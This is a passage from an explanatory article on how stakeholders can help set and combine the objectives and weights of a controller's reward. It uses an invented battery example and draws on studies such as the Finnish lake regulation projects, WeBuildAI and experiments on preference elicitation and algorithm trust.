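An approximate weight is good enough if small errors do not change the decision. *Weight stability intervals for multi criteria decision analysis* (2026) defines a weight stability interval as the range of a weight over which the ranking of the options stays the same. For the battery, the full ranking changes at 67, 100 and 150 euros per unit of wear, but the best policy changes only at 100. If the owner answers 150, the best policy stays the same unless the true value is more than a third lower. At 105, an error of about 5% could change the best policy, so the owner should think harder about the answer or get better data on wear.

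This test takes a few lines of arithmetic when the list of policies is fixed. A controller is harder to test because each weight may lead to a policy that is not on the list. The company should therefore train it at a few weights around the chosen one, say 75, 150 and 300 euros. This combines the two approaches with little extra effort. A swing question gives a rough price, and a small set of policies trained near that price shows the owner how a slightly different answer would change the results.

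The owner should revise the weights when the facts behind them change, such as the cost of a new battery, the carbon price or the battery's expected future income. If only the range of results changes, the owner should recalculate any normalised weights but keep the price the same.

If only the owner's preferences change, they can switch to another stored policy at once. But if electricity prices or the equipment change, the stored results are out of date and the company has to compute the front again. A weight chosen from the old front is then out of date too, because the owner accepted it for the results it gave at the time.

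## How can people without technical training help define the objectives?

So far the battery's owner has chosen the weights alone. But the maintenance team knows which faults follow a week of hard cycling, and the neighbours know how loud the cooling fans are at night. Both groups can help define the objectives without writing a formula if the company asks them the right questions.

| Contribution | Question for the neighbours | What the engineer does with the answer |
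|---|---|---|
| Missing objective | What would bother you about living beside this site? | Adds noise to the list |
| Measure | Where and when does the noise matter? | Records decibels at bedroom windows at night |
| Weight | What payment would make up for one more loud night? | Puts a price on loud nights |
| Limit | What should never happen? | Caps fan noise after eleven |
| Verdict | Which of these two simulated weeks was better? | Checks the reward, or learns one |

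### Objectives that people forget

People often omit important objectives when asked what they want. In three studies reported in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants left out nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as relevant to them. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as those they had listed. A controller will sacrifice whatever its reward omits, so a single round of interviews is a weak basis for specifying the reward.

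Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found two ways to help people list more objectives of the same quality. One was to give them the names of categories. The other was to warn them that important objectives were missing and challenge them to do better. The company could ask the neighbours about sleep, safety and money in turn, then tell them that their list is probably incomplete and ask again.

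An engineer then has to check that the controller can measure each objective. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) separates this step from finding the objectives and setting their weights. Its method learns the weights from people's choices between imagined outcomes that differ in at most two respects. For the battery, people might choose between 400 euros with one hour of loud fans and 700 euros with four. The method needs no trained controller, so people could make these choices before the company has built anything.

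In the tests, language models played the stakeholder and the facilitator who interviewed it, and the choices came from a preset reward or another language model. The learned rewards matched the intended ones more closely than rewards a language model wrote directly from a description.

### Goals or rewards?

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, compared goals and rewards as ways for lay people to direct a system. Most of the 30 participants in their main studies had never taken an AI course. Half of the participants watched videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and tried to specify the behaviour they saw. To set a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To set a reward, they scored combinations of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The other half saw a finished goal or reward and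 picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

| Test | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify a behaviour | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Specify it after clearer videos | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Specify the suitcase task, scoring facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict a behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Goals did badly in the first test because people included facts that were true during the task but not at the end, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Once the videos showed when a fact stopped being true, the difference almost disappeared. In the main study, specifying rewards took more time than specifying goals (149 seconds against 82) and more effort (12.7 against 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20), and 87% of participants found goals easier.

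Rani and colleagues conclude that lay people handle rewards about as well as goals. Even so, between a third and just over half of the rewards were wrong, in tasks with only six or seven facts, no chance events and no conflict between objectives. Participants also copied a behaviour they had just seen, whereas the neighbours would have to decide what they want. (Training is no guarantee either, as the study by Booth and colleagues showed.)

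The prediction result may be more useful to the company, which could explain a proposed reward to the neighbours, show them three simulated days and ask which one the reward would produce. If they chose wrongly, they would not yet understand the reward well enough to approve it.

### Learning from verdicts

People who cannot state a rule can often still judge an example. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that uses such judgements. A person comments on a few recorded runs. A language model then suggests features the person seems to care about and others to consider, and the person replies. The model uses the whole conversation to evaluate new runs on that person's behalf.

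In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully. The system matched their later judgements with 68% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A version without the reflective conversation reached 59%. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car. The system reached 65%, and the version without the conversation reached 53%.

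Participants meant very different things by "respectful". Blair and colleagues counted 12 features in their reasoning, and only one pair of people used the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's pooled judgements scored 48%, no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, and a pooled network reached 77%, although it had 30 examples per person while the conversational system had six. Pooling judgements therefore works only if people largely agree.

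The system used GPT-3.5, which today's models far surpass, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what is now possible. Part of the gain may also come from people moving towards the system's account of them, a problem that a better model would not remove. Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions, and participants gave the test judgements only after the conversation.

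A system can also ask people about objectives that earlier teaching neglected. In *Asking Smarter Questions* by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), 12 people chose between pairs of simulated movements of a robot arm carrying coffee. They had been told to keep the cup upright, near the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The researchers gave the robot poor initial information about one of these objectives. The robot learned a better reward when it aimed its questions at that objective or told people which objective it was unsure about, and it learned the best reward when it did both.

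Naming the objective made the questions easier, but some participants felt constrained, and one was unsure how much to prioritise the named objective over the others. The simulations point to the same difficulty. When only one objective had been neglected, rewards learned from these questions improved at first and then got worse. If the company asks the neighbours to consider only noise, it learns which week was quieter, but not how much revenue a quiet week is worth.

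### When does a question steer the answer?

The interface can change the preferences people state even when their values stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a scoring system for a delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. Routes can be judged by the points collected along the way or by how close the decisions came to the best possible, and these two standards can disagree. For example, a battery controller that sells all its stored energy at noon and happens to catch a freak price spike does well by the first standard but perhaps badly by the second.

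| Change to the interface | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each route's figure for one standard | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both standards |
| Train people to use one standard | 10 | Yes, for both |
| Train them in one game, test in another | 10 | Only for points collected |
| Reword the question | 9 | Clearly only for points collected |

The wording differed only slightly between groups, with one asked "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to move people towards a third standard moved them significantly towards decision quality instead. A designer can't be sure what effect rewording a question will have without testing it.

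Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to influence how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This can help when the learning algorithm assumes that people are judging results but they are judging decisions. The algorithm will then misinterpret their answers, and a clearer question prevents this. In most of the study's tests, the learned reward improved.

The same tools can also steer people towards the answer a company wants. Suppose the battery company shows the maintenance team each day's revenue in large figures and leaves out the wear. More of the team would probably favour hard cycling, even though their values hadn't changed. Information helps if people would want it whichever option they favoured, and if they know how the company will use their answers. The company can test its display by showing revenue first to half the team and wear first to the other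 half. If the two halves rank the days differently, the company should not yet treat either ranking as the team's view.

### Combining three rankings

Suppose the company has asked everyone fairly and still has three different rankings of the battery's policies:

- **Owner:** hard, middle, gentle
- **Maintenance team:** gentle, middle, hard
- **Neighbours:** middle, gentle, hard

The owner's ranking follows from a price of 50 euros per unit of wear. The team's ranking does not follow from its price of 120 euros. At that price, hard cycling loses 200 euros and the middle policy loses 320, but the team ranks hard cycling last because it also dreads the night-time call-outs. No price on wear can produce the neighbours' ranking. They like moderate use because it steadies the voltage in their street, but dislike hard cycling because it keeps the fans running all night. A ranking that no price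 can produce suggests that the list of objectives is incomplete.

The company could ask each group for a price on wear and average the answers, but no single price selects the middle policy, so an average cannot select it either. The owner's price is 50 euros and the team's is 120, so the average selects hard cycling if the neighbours name a price below 130 euros and the gentle policy if they name a higher one, although they prefer the middle policy to both.

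A Borda count uses the rankings directly. Each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. The middle policy gets 4 points, the gentle one 3 and hard cycling 2. The middle policy also beats each of the others by two groups to one.

Voting has its own weaknesses. If the team moved the middle policy to last place, whether as a tactic or because it considered only the cost of wear, all three policies would tie on 3 points, and majority votes would go round in the circle described earlier. The result also depends on which options are listed. If the company added two slightly worse versions of the gentle policy, which everyone ranked just below the original, there would be five options and four points for first place, and the gentle policy would beat the middle one by 9 points to 8. Removing dominated policies before the vote prevents this.

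Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose each group scores the policies from 0 for its worst to 10 for its best:

| Policy | Owner | Team | Neighbours | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 80 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The sum favours the gentle policy. The maximin rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, favours the middle one. So does the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. (The table leaves out alternating hard and gentle days, because a quiet night does not make up for a loud one.)

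Bargaining favours whoever controls what happens if talks fail. The product in the table is calculated as if each group would get its worst outcome, but the owner may run the battery hard. Any agreement would then have to give the owner at least 10, and only hard cycling does. If the battery must instead stay idle until everyone agrees, the team can hold out for the gentle policy.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

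The sum has the best-known theoretical defence, which goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. As described earlier, he proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if all of them, and the group as a whole, judge gambles by average utility and the group is indifferent whenever every member is. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, writes this for policies as

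$$V_{\text{group}}(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

where $V_i(p)$ is person $i$'s utility from policy $p$, $w_i$ is that person's weight and $c$ is a constant. The same weights apply in every situation.

Adding people's utilities is different from averaging their prices for wear. If the neighbours count double, the sums become 10, 26 and 24, and the middle policy has the highest sum. It can come first because the neighbours' scores reflect noise and voltage, which a price on wear does not include. If the owner counts double instead, the sums are 20, 18 and 17, and hard cycling does. To choose the weights, the company needs some way to compare one group's gain with another's loss.

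Pitis points out that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. If the neighbours think a battery fire is a thousand times likelier than the owner does, the groups have to agree on the risk before they add up their preferences. Another objection concerns fairness. Suppose the fans must face one of two equally crowded streets. The sum is the same whether the company picks a street or tosses a coin, but many people would consider the coin toss fairer. A group that insists on the coin toss breaks one of the theorem's conditions on gambles.

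### When people discount the future differently

Suppose the owner values next year half as much as this year, while the team values it at 90%. A year of hard cycling is worth 0.5 to the owner and nothing to the team, and a gentle year is worth 0.3 to the team and nothing to the owner. (The numbers come from Pitis, whose example is a person torn between play and work.) Adding up the two groups' values gives:

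| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Hard every year | 1.00 |
| Gentle every year | 3.00 |
| Hard this year, then gentle | 3.20 |
| Hard for two years, then gentle | 3.18 |

The best plan is one hard year followed by gentle ones. But repeating the calculation a year later gives the same plan, starting with another hard year. The battery ends up cycling hard every year, which is the worst plan in the table.

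Pitis proves that this problem is general. If people may discount at different rates and everyone has some influence, no group preference can meet Harsanyi's conditions and also remain consistent with its earlier plans, unless it depends on the past. Multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every step solves the problem. After the first hard year, the owner's weight is 0.5 and the team's is 0.9. Another hard year followed by gentle ones is then worth 2.68, compared with 2.70 for starting the gentle years at once, so the battery keeps to the plan. The controller needs to store only one extra number per person.

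Under this rule the impatient owner loses influence over time, and the preferences of today's stakeholders bind later ones, including people who have not yet moved into the street. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade slowly in favour of current ones. In an example where tastes change, the first planners lost less than 0.1% of their value when the fading was slow. The problem disappears if everyone discounts at the same rate. An ordinary reward function imposes a common rate, usually without anyone asking the stakeholders.

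### A framework with several stakeholders

*A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) combines several of these rules in one system. Each stakeholder has a reward function that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A prediction model estimates how likely each outcome is, and the system uses these estimates to calculate each stakeholder's expected reward for each action. It then tries different compromise rules, including maximin and Nash bargaining, and keeps the one that does best on measures chosen by the user.

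One test used real loan records, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders. The possible actions were to grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. Methods that relied on prediction alone tended to be more accurate, while the compromise rules led to more equal treatment of different groups and a wider variety of recommended actions. A second test, on home visits for infants, had a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent as stakeholders.

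The researchers invented the stakeholders' rewards, using rules of thumb and some random variation. No bank, applicant or parent took part, whereas stakeholders did in the projects on Finnish lakes and donated food described in the next section. When the researchers made the invented rewards more selfish, performance and fairness conflicted more, so the results depend on what the researchers assumed people want. The user must also weight the measures used to choose a compromise rule, and can use those weights to favour one stakeholder without changing anyone's reward. The framework also assumes that people report their preferences honestly.

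### Who is invited?

The choice of participants can change the result as much as the voting rule. If the battery company invites an investor who shares the owner's ranking and leaves out the neighbours, the Borda count gives hard cycling 4 points, the middle policy 3 and the gentle one 2. The winner changes from the middle policy to hard cycling, even though every participant has an equal say. The company must also decide whether to count groups or people. Counting groups gives one owner, five technicians and two hundred neighbours three equal votes, whereas counting people lets the neighbours decide almost everything.

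The people who draw up the list usually belong to the project. *Fair Agents* (2026), a paper on personalised AI systems, notes that developer teams often control the design and may have different values from other people affected. Volunteers are also a narrow group. Blair and colleagues recruited all their participants at one university and warn that the results may not apply to a broader population. A public meeting about the battery on a weekday evening would miss night-shift workers, who sleep by day and may suffer most from daytime fan noise.

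Vineis and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people for show but keeps the decisions to itself. They cite an argument that affected people need a say in a system's design and a lasting role in monitoring and auditing it. For the battery, the neighbours would need access to the noise records and the right to reopen the list of objectives, because some of them will find out what bothers them only after the fans have run for a summer.

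## What happened when stakeholders helped set objectives in real projects?

Dam operators control the water level in almost all of Finland's largest lakes. Most of these regulation schemes date from the 1950s and 1960s, when the aim was to generate hydropower and prevent floods, and ecology and recreation mattered less. By the 1990s there was strong political pressure to change this. *Interactive multi-criteria decision analysis in the collaborative management of watercourses* (Marttunen, 2011) describes five projects in which power companies, fishermen, residents and others helped to set new objectives. Four concerned lake regulation, and the fifth, on the river Kokemäenjoki, compared ways of preventing floods.

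| Project | Years | Personal interviews | Steering group meetings | Postal questionnaires (response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Oulujärvi | 1989–1993 | 35 | 6 | 2,858 (38%) |
| River Kokemäenjoki | 1990–1993 | 24 | 9 | Interviewees only |
| Lake Päijänne | 1995–1999 | 20 | 13 | 2,511 (79%) |
| Four lakes in Pirkanmaa | 2000–2003 | 36 | 7 | 3,216 (36%) |
| Lake Koitere | 2004–2006 | 18 | 11 | 225 (60%) |

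The projects typically began with distrust. Everyone had their own idea of a good water level, often far from existing practice, and some people strongly resented the organisation in charge. Each project had a steering group of authorities, hydropower companies, non-governmental organisations, fishermen and recreational users. A typical group met about ten times for four to six hours, so each member spent 40 to 60 hours in meetings.

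### The decision analysis interview

The 133 personal interviews used a computer model of the participant's preferences. In most of the projects they went roughly as follows:

1. The steering group and the researchers agree on the objectives and the alternatives, and estimate what each alternative would do.
2. The analyst demonstrates the method at a meeting and sends everyone a workbook with these estimates and questions about their importance.
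3. In the interview, the participant weights the objectives in a value tree, a diagram that sorts them into branches.
4. The software immediately shows the overall weights as bars and gives each alternative a score.
5. The participant explains the weights and corrects anything that looks wrong, such as a weight or an estimated impact.
6. They repeat this until the participant accepts the result, then test how far it depends on the numbers.

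Suppose the company uses this method to interview one of the invented battery's technicians. The tree has two branches, money and equipment, and the equipment branch divides into wear and night-time call-outs. She gives each branch half the weight, then splits the equipment half 30% to wear and 70% to call-outs. Out of 100 points, revenue therefore gets 50, wear 15 and call-outs 35. The table scores each policy from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each objective.

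| Policy | Revenue | Wear | Call-outs | First total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 54 | 57 |
| Gentle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 60 |

The middle policy ranks first, which surprises her because she prefers the gentle one. The bars show that revenue counts more than three times as much as wear. She decides that this is too much and lowers the money branch's weight to 40%, after which the gentle policy ranks first.

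A stakeholder who revises her weights may be correcting a careless answer, or she may be adjusting them until they justify a choice she has already made. Asking for her reasons helps the analyst tell which. Marttunen noticed that people answered more carefully with an analyst present than on their own, and the analyst could correct misunderstandings immediately. But an analyst can also steer the answers.

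Both the method and its purpose changed over the years. The first projects used the analytic hierarchy process, but the many pairwise comparisons frustrated participants. Later interviews used a simpler rating method and showed the range of impacts clearly, as in swing weighting. The first 59 interviews, covered in Marttunen and Hämäläinen (1995), *Decision analysis interviews in environmental impact assessment*, were meant to clarify stakeholders' opinions and increase public participation. In the last three projects, the method provided the framework for the whole planning process.

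In Pirkanmaa and at Koitere, participants designed their own policies instead of judging ready-made ones. They specified which impacts mattered and which water level suited each purpose. A spreadsheet model turned their answers into target levels for five points in the year. It then calculated how closely an operator could meet those targets in wet and dry years, and what the ecological, social and economic effects would be. Three of these personal targets were studied further.

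### What the lake projects achieved

No alternative was everybody's favourite in any of the projects. The analysts presented individual results and identified groups with similar opinions rather than averaging the weights. *Participatory multicriteria decision analysis with Web-HIPRE* (Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Marttunen, 2004) reports that people in the Lake Päijänne project also examined the preference models of some typical stakeholders together, to understand one another's views better.

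All four regulation projects ended with agreement on recommendations after long discussions in the steering groups. Each agreement was a compromise, and some stakeholders were disappointed because they had hoped for larger changes in water levels. Marttunen thought it was more important for people to come to see each other's priorities as legitimate than to agree on the weights, which he did not consider essential. A battery company could aim for the same, since the owner and the maintenance team might accept a limit on hard cycling while still disagreeing about the price of wear.

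Some participants in the Päijänne project said that the interviews had softened their rigid opinions. Considering wet and dry conditions separately also helped them understand that no single set of water levels would suit every year. In his thesis defence lecture, *Lectio praecursoria* (2011), Marttunen reports that participants found the immediate feedback very useful. He also believes that they trusted the result more because they could see how their answers affected it. The measure of acceptance here is agreement within the steering groups, supported by participants' comments and the analyst's impressions.

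The clearest practical effect was on the law. Before 1994, it was hard to change an old scheme if the licence holder, usually a power company or the state, objected. Amendments to the Finnish Water Act that year made changes much easier, and their drafters took the good experience at Oulujärvi into account. The agreed recommendations also called for monitoring, so that operators could adjust measures that did not work. However, recommendations have an effect only if operators follow them, so the four agreements do not prove that the lakes were better run.

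### Models that vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built participants' preferences directly into an algorithm, whereas the Finnish interviews informed human negotiators. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food from shops and canteens. A dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers handled over 100 donations each on busy days and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations.

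The charity wanted to lighten the dispatchers' work and spread the food more fairly. These aims involved a trade-off, because donors are often in wealthier areas and sending food where need is greatest could mean longer drives. The researchers described each possible recipient by eight factors, including travel time, local poverty, access to fresh food and the time since its last donation. They took these factors from an earlier study of the same stakeholders, keeping those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data.

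The project began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. A program used the answers to learn each person's weights for a weighted sum of the factors. Most participants then wrote their own scoring rules, and many went on to answer more questions to retrain the learned model.

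Fifteen people compared two models, one learned and one made of rules they had written by hand, without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new questions, compared with 78% for the hand-written rules. One man preferred his own rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than from a series of individual decisions.

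The two methods could also bring out different preferences in the same person. One employee favoured poor areas when she wrote rules, but thought about daily operations and travel time when she compared pairs. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A company that used only one method might mistake the effect of that method for a fixed preference.

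When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. Participants proposed how to divide the votes, on average giving 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Under this split, each employee had about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. Almost all participants were glad that a human still decided.

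### Did the allocations improve?

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with the dispatchers' decisions. The Gini index in the table measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every recipient gets the same number of donations, to 100, where one recipient gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
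| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, and distances fell slightly. Participation doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, which is more equal still, so any method that stopped dispatchers from returning to recipients they already knew would have helped. The weights had more effect on which areas received food. Random choice and the dispatchers both served areas roughly in proportion to the recipients on the list, while the voting models favoured poorer areas.

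A fairer comparison would have been with an algorithm whose weights the staff had chosen alone. The test was also a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and the algorithm was not yet in use. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page describes later work to extend the method to a broader audience.

### Perceived fairness and trust

In interviews, all participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups had made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. Eight felt more positive about the charity or more sympathetic towards it, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. Four felt more motivated to take part in its work. Participants reported these attitudes before they had any experience of the algorithm's decisions in practice.

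Openness, however, made one volunteer trust the charity less. When she saw the average model for each group, she found that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still trusted the algorithm and called it fair, because everyone had helped to build it. Some neighbours might react the same way if the battery company showed them how little its owner cared about noise. That doesn't justify hiding the weights, since the volunteer's lower trust was a reasonable response to what she had learned.

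The staff learned that the volunteers' models varied widely. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some models gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee suspected that the charity had mostly heard from the people who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether to favour medium-sized or large recipient organisations.

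### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of involvement

Marttunen says he cannot claim the interviews caused the agreements, because nobody can run two identical projects with interviews in only one of them. The lake projects also produced new research, held public meetings and kept the same people working together for up to four years, any of which could have led to a compromise. He designed the interviews, conducted many of them and judged their success himself, so someone less involved might have judged them differently.

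Selection is a bigger problem in the food project. Participants had answered an email from the charity, so they were probably already interested in it and well disposed towards it. Eight of the 23 left before the end, mostly because their schedules or jobs had changed, so their views on the finished algorithm are missing. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

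The attention participants received may also matter. They met the researchers four or five times over a year, and one donor thought the algorithm was fair partly because he had come to know and trust the people building it. A company that sent out an online form might not get the same response.

Involving stakeholders also changes the policy, so the effect of being involved is hard to separate from the effect of a better result. If the battery company consults the neighbours and then runs the fans more quietly at night, they may approve because they were heard, because they sleep better, or both. To separate these effects, the company would have to give two similar streets the same quiet controller and consult only one of them. Role play offers more control, and Hämäläinen, Kettunen and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluating a framework for multi-stakeholder decision support in water resources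 management*, used it to test a negotiation method for lake regulation. But they wanted to find out whether the method was practical, and the students who took part had no lakeside property at stake.

Trials of controllers in real buildings don't fill this gap. Shi and Jones measured discomfort in an occupied home by temperature, not by what the occupants thought of the controller. In the hotel studied by Ali and colleagues, nobody carries out the controller's advice, so guests have had nothing to judge.

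### What is usually open to participants?

Both projects gave people more influence than most projects do. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines 80 research papers describing participatory work on AI systems and draws on interviews with 12 people who had written some of them.

| What the project did | Papers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let stakeholders shape the user interface | 80 |
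| Had project leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Sought help in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let stakeholders influence the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community stakeholders throughout | 3 |
| Let stakeholders reject AI as a solution | 0 |

For the battery, the usual approach would be to ask the neighbours how an app should display the noise level, but not how heavily the reward should weigh noise. The zero in the last row is partly due to how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers, since a project that dropped AI would be unlikely to appear in a collection of AI projects. The survey covers research published by 2023, and companies' unpublished work may look different.

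Many of the people interviewed wanted to involve stakeholders more. They blamed short deadlines, limited funds and targets set by senior management, and, in universities, pressure to publish quickly. Often they could discuss how an organisation would use AI, but not whether it would. One interviewee called full participation impossible because participants would have to come to the office and make every decision with him. Delgado and colleagues regard this as a caricature of participation that helps excuse weaker forms of involvement.

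### Cover for a decision already made

Delgado and colleagues summarise a harsher explanation from critics, who say organisations may consult people for show or use their answers for goals those people never chose. Some critics call it "pseudo-participation" when participants can only select from or evaluate options that someone else has drawn up. By that standard, even a fair vote on the battery's three policies would be suspect if the neighbours could not propose a fourth.

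Limited consultation may still be worthwhile, and Delgado and colleagues do not think every project should hand control to its stakeholders. In Tech Policy Press, Meg Young, who studies technology governance, argues that affected communities can direct developers towards problems found on the ground instead of ones imposed from above. The food charity's experience supports the case for limited consultation, because its staff kept the largest share of the votes and still learned that the charity had been wrong about its volunteers, which was useful to know.

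This reply works only if the organisation can still act on what it hears, and the critics are right about projects where it can't. A simple safeguard is to publish a list of the open decisions before the first meeting and report afterwards what changed and why. If the battery company has already signed a contract that requires hard cycling every evening, a vote on the three policies would be for show. The company should tell the neighbours about the contract and ask about things it can still change, such as quieter fans.

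## Do experiments show that involvement raises acceptance?

The lake projects and the food charity could not separate the effect of consulting people from the effect of giving them a better policy. An experiment can separate the two by choosing at random who is consulted. There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigned some lay people to help design a controller's reward and others to have no part in it, then compared how willing the two groups were to accept the result.

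To test whether consultation raises approval of the invented battery, the company would have to repeat the earlier two-street comparison in many streets, choosing at random which ones to consult. Suppose half of the unconsulted neighbours approve and consultation raises this to 60%. The company would need about 770 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but only 200 live beside the battery. In practice it would need more than 770, because people in the same street influence each other's opinions.

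Researchers have studied people who influence a forecasting program, a robot or a division of goods, and people who only read that others had a say. None of these studies concerns energy or water, and they measure acceptance in different ways.

### A program that adopts people's weights

The study closest to this question varied a program's reward but did not ask people to set it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) had 54 students search a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a program recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first, which was safer but slower. The program's reward was a weighted sum of health lost and time lost.

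Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different version of the program each time. One version kept its own weights. Another estimated the student's weights from their choices, but only to predict what they would do. The third, adaptive version used the estimate as its own reward. The table shows average trust in the program's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the program knew at the start | Kept its own weights | Estimated the student's weights but kept its own | Adopted the student's weights |
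|---|---|---|---|
| A good estimate from earlier participants (30 students) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Nothing (24 students) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Adopting the student's weights raised trust only when the program started with no information about them. When it started with a good estimate, students trusted all three versions about equally but were less inclined to rely on the adaptive version than on the one that kept its weights (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suggest that adaptation may have made the program harder to predict.

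These results suggest that people trust a program with suitable weights, whoever chose them. They don't show what happens when people choose the weights themselves. The students marked on a slider how much they cared about health and time, but the researchers used the answers to score performance, not to set the program's reward.

### Influence over a forecast

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, let people influence a program directly. Algorithm aversion is the distrust people develop after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. The researchers paid 157 German students to forecast a share price in ten rounds, with more pay for better forecasts. Before the first round, each student chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on a program's. The researchers used this choice to measure acceptance.

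| What students could do if they chose the program | Chose the program | Share | Program's average error (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 of 52 | 44% | 13.40 |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 5 euros | 36 of 52 | 69% | 13.52 |
| Choose one weight in the program's design | 31 of 53 | 58% | 13.30 |

An adjustment of 5 euros was small, since the share price averaged about 100 euros. Students who were allowed to adjust the forecasts by that much changed them by only 2.11 euros on average. Students in the design group chose one of four levels for how heavily the program should weigh market sentiment.

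Choosing that weight resembles choosing a weight in a reward, but the weight on sentiment affects a forecast's accuracy, and everyone wanted accurate forecasts. People can disagree about a weight on fan noise even when they know all the facts, because it expresses what they want.

The students also chose before they had influenced anything. The experiment therefore measures how much the offer of influence appealed to them, and cannot show how people feel about a program after helping to design it.

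The option to adjust forecasts came from an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018). As Gubaydullina and colleagues describe it, people used an imperfect algorithm more often if they could change its forecasts, however much they could change them. People who could make only slight changes were no less satisfied with the process than people who could make unlimited ones. Gubaydullina and colleagues based the design option on studies that had changed an algorithm's inputs and their weights, such as Kawaguchi's (2021) field experiment with a retail business.

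### What fifty people per group can show

Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that influence over the process in general is not decisive, and that people want the final say over results. Their data are too weak to support so firm a conclusion. The share choosing the program was 14 percentage points higher in the design group than in the group with no influence. If influence over the design had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven (p = 0.144). The difference could therefore be due to chance, but the result does not show that influence over the design has no effect.

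A confidence interval makes the difference clear. For two groups with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the true gap plausibly lies within

$$p_2 - p_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Applied to the counts above, this gives:

| Comparison | Gap (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting forecasts against no influence | 25 | 7 to 43 | 0.010 |
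| Adjusting the design against no influence | 14 | −5 to 33 | 0.144 |
| Adjusting forecasts against adjusting the design | 11 | −8 to 29 | 0.25 |

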